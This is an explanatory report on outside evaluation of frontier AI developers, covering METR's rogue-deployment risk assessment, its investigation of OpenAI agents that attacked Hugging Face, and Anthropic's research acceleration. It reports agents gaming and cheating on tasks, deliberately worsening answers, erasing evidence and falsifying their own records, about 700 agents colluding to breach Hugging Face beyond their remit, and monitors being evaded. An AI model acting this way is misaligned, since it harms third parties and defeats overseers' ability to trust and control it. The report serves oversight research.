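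The danger of theft is real. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite this as an example of accidental exposure. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies.

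Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means that its contribution is limited or indirect. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction from know-how | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
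| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

Even black-box access carries a medium risk of theft, because an attacker can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Developers therefore can't assume that only access deeper than an API is risky. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical, so the matrix is better for choosing precautions than for estimating how likely an attack is.

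The matrix also puts activations and weights in the same category. The high risk of theft comes mainly from someone copying the weights, but Apollo's minimum list includes activations, which a developer could provide while keeping the weights on its own servers.

### Inspecting a model without being able to copy it

Casper and colleagues call this arrangement "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator can run any analysis on the model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. In principle, this allows all the white-box techniques they list, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning.

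*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considers how to give evaluators deeper access remotely. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluation on the developer's premises but thought it unfeasible at the time. For remote work they suggest, among other measures, secure enclaves and differential privacy. Secure enclaves isolate data and programs from the rest of the computer. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of noise to results so that nobody can infer much about any single record, which protects personal data but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

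Hurel and colleagues match precautions to each risk. To guard against theft, they suggest enclaves, environments from which nobody can export files, and records of each session. To limit damage from stolen passwords, they recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and accounts that give evaluators only the access they need. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches, and developers can check an evaluator's security before work starts.

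These measures address the objection about theft better than the one about staff time. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control on their list, and someone has to build an enclave before an evaluator can use it. A developer can spread the cost by reusing the system for later models, but a small developer may find the initial build expensive.

Some precautions also reduce the evaluator's independence. If the developer reviews session records to look for theft, it can see which tests the evaluator ran and prepare the next model for them. Restricting that review to a separate security team would help, though outsiders would have to trust the developer to keep that team from sharing what it sees.

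Another problem for remote evaluators is that they see only what the developer's server returns, so they could have white-box access to the wrong model. An enclave that protects the weights doesn't by itself prove that they belong to the model the public will use, or that the activations come from the input the evaluator sent. Tlaie and Farrell include verification of inputs and outputs among the technical solutions they consider.

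## Four companies assessed together: METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses four companies together: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most outside tests look at one model shortly before its release. The report focuses on the AI agents used inside the companies, meaning models that can run commands and use tools on their own. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May.

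METR wanted to know whether these agents could act against the company that built them and escape its control. It focused on one way this might happen, a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent working for an engineer might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running.

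METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt those actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read the raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

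### Why models used only inside a company matter

A developer's staff can use a model before outsiders know it exists, and the developer may never release it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's staff were working with several unreleased models by November 2026. A test tied to a public release comes too late for such models, or never happens.

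Internal agents also work in an unusually sensitive setting. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, points out that an agent often has the same permissions as the employee who runs it. An AI company also has enormous computing power, which a rogue agent would need to run more copies of itself. And the agents may be helping to build the next model, so sabotage could affect systems the public later uses.

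### Means: good engineers, poor conspirators

METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They did best on tasks where a program or a quick measurement could check their progress, such as finding security flaws or making software run faster. On such tasks, they could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the evidence included four of METR's own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

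The models were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR's tester at Anthropic wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models could barely tell them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that was right 60 per cent of the time could easily score near chance, so the test can't rule out a little skill. But the models also made obvious mistakes when they tried such strategies themselves. They gave incoherent justifications and checked on their own sabotage in ways that attracted attention.

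This weakness extends beyond sabotage. 80,000 Hours describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, but made nothing. METR suggests that agents struggle when they can't make many small attempts and learn quickly from the results. An agent trying to stay hidden has this problem because one bad attempt may expose it.

The reassurance may not last, since developers are trying hard to make their models better at long-term planning, for ordinary commercial reasons.

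METR published a survey of 349 technical workers eight days before the Frontier Risk Report. The results offer some indirect evidence of how useful agents had become, but it was not a survey of the four companies' staff. METR (2026) recruited software engineers, academics, researchers, founders and others, largely through public directories, GitHub, social media and its contacts. About 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks.

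The survey distinguished between speed and value. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but gain little if the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Across three questions about the value of respondents' work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR recommends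 that AI companies run better surveys that include managers and cover value. That would improve on the survey of 16 staff in Anthropic's February risk report, but it wouldn't show whether an agent could run a hidden operation.

### Motive: agents that cheat to finish a task

The evidence on motive came largely from agents that had broken rules. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR collected these from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests, and rated each on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to hide this.

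In one case, an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task, but it used something else and inserted code to erase the evidence, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026). In another, a model obtained the answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

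Agents cheated most when a task was very hard or impossible. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Developers' system cards usually report much lower rates, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty.

METR also considered the incentives that training creates and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given flaws. It sensibly put little weight on standard propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, since a model may recognise a staged test. But companies can report only the real incidents they notice, and they may not report all of those. The 44 cases show that the behaviour occurred at several developers, but not how often.

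METR found that agents broke rules for a limited purpose, which was to complete a task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Cheating could still lead to a rogue deployment, because agents usually work with a fixed amount of computing power and may want more to finish the task. An agent with that motive would probably have little reason to keep a hidden operation going after the task ended. It could still do serious damage before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face two months after the report.

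Nobody has a reliable way to rule out deeper motives. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, wrote in a personal essay that September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a developer's alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or just better at the benchmark.

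### Opportunity: monitoring that mostly works

Opportunity depends on the company as well as the model. METR thought that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models had to reason in words to solve hard tasks. It based this partly on non-public details of the models' architecture, which showed that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without its chain of thought. METR also tested how well models performed on four benchmarks without such reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be.

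The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the text easy to read without making it an accurate account of the model's thinking. METR had to take the companies' word for this, and a company may not know about unintended effects of its own training, as Anthropic had discovered with Opus 4.

Monitoring varied in quality. The companies' systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they could be disabled or fooled. The most direct evidence came from David Rein, the METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Rein played the part of a misaligned model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But he could plan in private, which a model that reasons in words can't easily do. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered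 his notes.

Rein estimated that a misaligned model that tried to do anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic was fixing the problems as he found them. Other safeguards limited what an agent could do. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours.

Only Anthropic had a tester of this kind, and a member of its staff came up with the idea separately from the four-company assessment. For the other companies, METR had to rely more on what they said about their monitoring. Readers therefore learn most about the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but this doesn't mean that its monitoring was the worst.

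### How far an agent could have got

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. To do that, an agent would have had to avoid serious mistakes for a long time while evidence accumulated in network records, cloud logs and bills.

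The word "plausibly" matters because METR was judging what could happen, based on separate evidence for means, motive and opportunity. 80,000 Hours leaves the word out when it says that models now have all three at all four companies.

The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on the company noticing that something is wrong. An agent that can't survive an investigation might still do some harm before anyone starts one. The conclusion also applies to a particular month. METR expected agents to become capable of much more robust rogue deployments in the coming months. By the time it published, more than two months had passed and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR did not say whether it had tested that model.

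### What the companies controlled

After its tests, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR gave them notice by sending a draft one week before planned publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

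METR had less favourable terms for some of its later work. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

The companies in the pilot had a different protection, which METR calls silent exit. A company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before this approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

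This can bias what the public sees even if every published statement is true. Suppose six companies join an assessment, the evaluator finds serious gaps in monitoring at two of them, and those two leave. The report would describe four companies with fairly good monitoring, and readers wouldn't know that the other two had taken part. Medical research has the same problem when drug companies publish only their successful trials.

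If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, those that remain should be safer than average. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible even at the four named companies would then be more worrying. The reassuring finding would be less useful, because it might not apply to a company that had left.

The option to leave silently can also affect an assessment when no company uses it. The evaluator knows that a company can withdraw its evidence if the process becomes too uncomfortable, and so has a reason not to press too hard. But without this option, some companies might have refused to join an untried process. A compromise would be to publish the number of companies that started, or to let companies leave silently only before they see any findings.

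### What METR left out

METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot. It relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it can't do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation. METR offered silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

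In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't support, but if METR didn't hold flattering claims to the same standard, the omissions would make the companies look better than they should.

The companies also removed some details that supported METR's main claims. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision. In later work, such as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had an explicit right to disclose whether the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

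METR stands by its conclusions. It says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it, and that the unflattering claims METR left out were not central. METR also had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. These are good reasons to believe METR reported its honest view, but they don't let anyone else check whether the missing evidence supports that view. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

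### What an assessment of four companies can tell the public

According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR wanted to repeat the pilot's company assessments at regular intervals and combine them into a public judgement of whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

A report on one product can describe what the model does in tests, but it usually can't show what permissions the developer gives its internal agents, whether anyone reads their logs, or how a more capable unreleased model behaves. By combining this information with its own tests, METR could put an upper limit on what the agents could do, without some of the caveats its earlier evaluations had needed. Assessing several companies can also show whether a problem is widespread. If agents from only one developer cheated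 on hard tasks, the cause might be a mistake in that company's training. METR found such incidents across developers, which suggests a shared cause.

Pooling the evidence may also make companies more willing to disclose it, since METR can describe an incident without naming the company involved. But readers then can't tell which company has the weakest safeguards. That matters because a dangerous rogue deployment needs to succeed at only one company, so the risk to the public depends more on the weakest safeguards in the industry than on the average. The company with the weakest safeguards may also not be among the four, since the report did not include developers such as xAI and DeepSeek.

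## Investigating an incident: the Hugging Face attack

On 7 July 2026, less than two months after METR published its four-company report, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of those then worked together to attack Hugging Face, without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

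OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face caught and contained it, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

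### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

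The agreement left out some of the hardest questions in METR's proposal for such investigations, published the day before. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that.

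About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had only the records of what the agents had done, and could not rerun the agents with different instructions to see whether they would behave the same way.

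OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the scope and terms, and nearly all the evidence was non-public. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected its decisions about drafting and redactions.

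### More text than people could read

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 30 years to read all 1,300.

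OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then another 200. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

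OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR concluded that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, though gaps in the transcripts reduced the share it could read to a bit over 90 per cent. With one message in 100 left unattributed, the true figure could be about 95 per cent, so "well over" is slightly optimistic on the sample alone.

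The investigators could not draw confident conclusions after their first visit. They discovered only on the third that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to one of the main agents.

To read this much material, the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, rated the examples they found, and then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could, but METR says they often had to defer to the agents.

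The readers made several mistakes. One reader left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

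This bias matters because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that its readers had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. A model from another developer might have been less likely to excuse the agents, and OpenAI could have run one on its own computers to keep the transcripts confidential. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face analyzed its own logs with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own hardware after other providers' safeguards failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers.

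METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident.

The evidence was also not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had deliberately created false records of what their commands did. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would be harder to find. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained further control of the systems that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the messages, but can't rule it out. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

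### Why the agents attacked

METR traces the attack to tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task.

The agents could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. They spent days trying to fool this scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

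The main evidence for this motive is the agents' chain of thought. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave, often several for each agent. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. It labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and say that the two motives were often hard to separate. They therefore concluded only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer.

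The agents' conduct fits this explanation. Before the attack, most of the activity on the message board was about ways to fool the scorer. One agent that had organised much of this work hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

In the samples METR examined, the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task, and METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was allowed. One agent's reasoning ended: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting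 a person, but none that tried.

METR found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people rather than the scorer or automated security checks. The AI readers' bias could affect this finding more than any other, and METR says it can't rule out a few much stronger examples.

### How closely they worked together

The evidence for coordination is better, because the investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents divided up the work, left notes for successors and warned one another about failed experiments. Some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments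 that would probably ruin their chances of passing.

One agent sent roughly 10 per cent of the assignments on the board during its active periods, though METR calls that estimate uncertain. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from that agent.

The effect of the coordination is less clear. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But METR never saw the agents find a general way past the scorer, and could not tell how much of their activity helped and how much was distraction. The agents' procedures were also uneven. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered. METR warns that its AI readers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

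### Checking the accounts against each other

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to Fortune, it is shorter than the outside report (37 pages compared with 91) but covers a longer period. OpenAI describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admits it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. The outside investigators did not check either claim.

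The two reports agree that an internal research model did most of the work in the attack, and OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. But this agreement is little extra evidence, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

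Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The logs showed what the intruder did and when, but not which model it was, and they gave little indication of how many agents were involved. Before METR's investigation, people believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

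In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. He inferred this from the agent's actions, while METR could also read its reasoning. Early reports said the agents' goal was to steal the test's answers. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes a later correction that softened this claim, and METR's findings weaken it further.

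The table separates evidence from outside OpenAI from evidence that depends on the company's records. Only the first three findings have both.

| Finding | Evidence from outside OpenAI | Evidence from OpenAI or its records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs | OpenAI's admission; transcripts read by METR |
| They entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July | Hugging Face's timeline, reported by Dubach | Transcripts |
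| They worked partly through a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison (2026) | Transcripts |
| About 700 agents took part | None | AI classification of the transcripts |
| An unreleased model did most of the work | None | OpenAI's statement; transcripts |
| The main aim was to understand the scorer | None | Chain of thought and messages |
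| Agents had used similar message boards since May | None | OpenAI's report and staff |

### What an incident can reveal

A test before release would probably not have included the main model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. An evaluator working over an API would also be unlikely to recreate the conditions, in which tens of thousands of agents ran for days with shared software and many impossible tasks. The attack showed that models would cooperate on a large scale without being told to, and that OpenAI could fail to notice.

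Investigating the incident also avoids a weakness of staged tests, where evaluators have to guess whether a model would attack a real company. The agents knew they were taking a test, but their reasoning shows that they understood Hugging Face was outside it.

But one incident can't show how often agents behave this way. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the message board, but METR chose its transcripts because they came from agents that had used the board. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Neither figure predicts what agents would do with ordinary work, where fewer tasks are impossible.

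The investigation also cannot show that the disclosed incidents were the only ones. According to Axios, OpenAI's report says its agents also accessed other companies' systems, but METR's remit did not include checking that. A duty to report incidents would not fully solve this problem, since in this case the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing from its inquiry into these incidents.

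## Eleven weeks inside one company: METR on the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Their work at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack took six days. METR published the Anthropic assessment on 5 November. The two organisations had planned it earlier in the year, and it is separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator programme.

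METR's estimate affects what Anthropic has to do next, because Anthropic has set itself a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold.

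### What METR saw

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of that data, so the public has only a summary, which Zvi quotes. It includes:

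- Training: the computing power used in many areas of training, and past improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, data and hardware use.
- Models: benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks, and forecasts of a future model's results.
- Staff and AI use: headcount, which people had contributed to which advances, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much each team thought AI helped.
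- Documents and interviews: internal analyses, papers on research that AI had done autonomously, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore can't say whether the company devotes as much computing power to safety as it claims.

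Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the company's best informed on this subject, met the team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR would have struggled to understand so much unfamiliar data without them, but it relied on employees of the company it was assessing to explain the evidence. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

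### From benchmark scores to "about twice as fast"

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that models from different years can be compared. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

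Because the estimate is a ratio, it depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the estimated acceleration is 1.9. But if the benchmarks understated early progress, and Anthropic's models were actually improving by 13 points a year, the acceleration would be about 1.5. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

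A comparison with other companies partly supports this worry. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

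METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost every version gave about two.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, because it also reflects interviews and evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most METR staff on the project hold this view, but they still disagree among themselves.

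The index favours well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at messier work. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, which makes further progress hard to measure. But the index can understate progress too. Rodriguez notes that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

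### Why unreleased models changed the picture

The scores of Anthropic's public models don't by themselves show a lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump, but progress before and after it could have been at the same rate. Zvi thinks this was a valid reading until METR added the company's internal models.

METR's data included three of these internal models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release it. The internal models kept improving at the faster rate. If Mythos had been a one-off, later models should have improved at the old, slower rate.

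The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to the addition of new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks the jump matters. Rodriguez reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord's argument. Training compute can grow at a steady average rate over several years but increase in large steps, and one large step within a single year would make progress that year look unusually fast.

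Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the test scores are just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. This fairly describes how METR reasoned, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the rest of the analysis is redacted.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
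| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

### How much of the extra speed is due to AI

METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this very uncertain. This is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress.

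Call the earlier pace 1. If the current pace is 2, the extra speed is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2, or 20 per cent faster than before. The same calculation works for the ends of METR's range:

| Current pace | Extra speed | Due to AI (80%) | Pace without AI's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
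| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The calculation assumes that the causes add up, so that removing AI's share would leave the rest unchanged. But the causes may depend on each other. New computing hardware might be less useful if people had to write all the code for the experiments that run on it. If the causes multiply instead, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.15. For a doubling, the choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters much less than whether 80 per cent is right.

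A pace of 1.2 also includes some help from AI. Anthropic's researchers already used AI to some extent before October 2025, and the calculation removes only what AI has added since.

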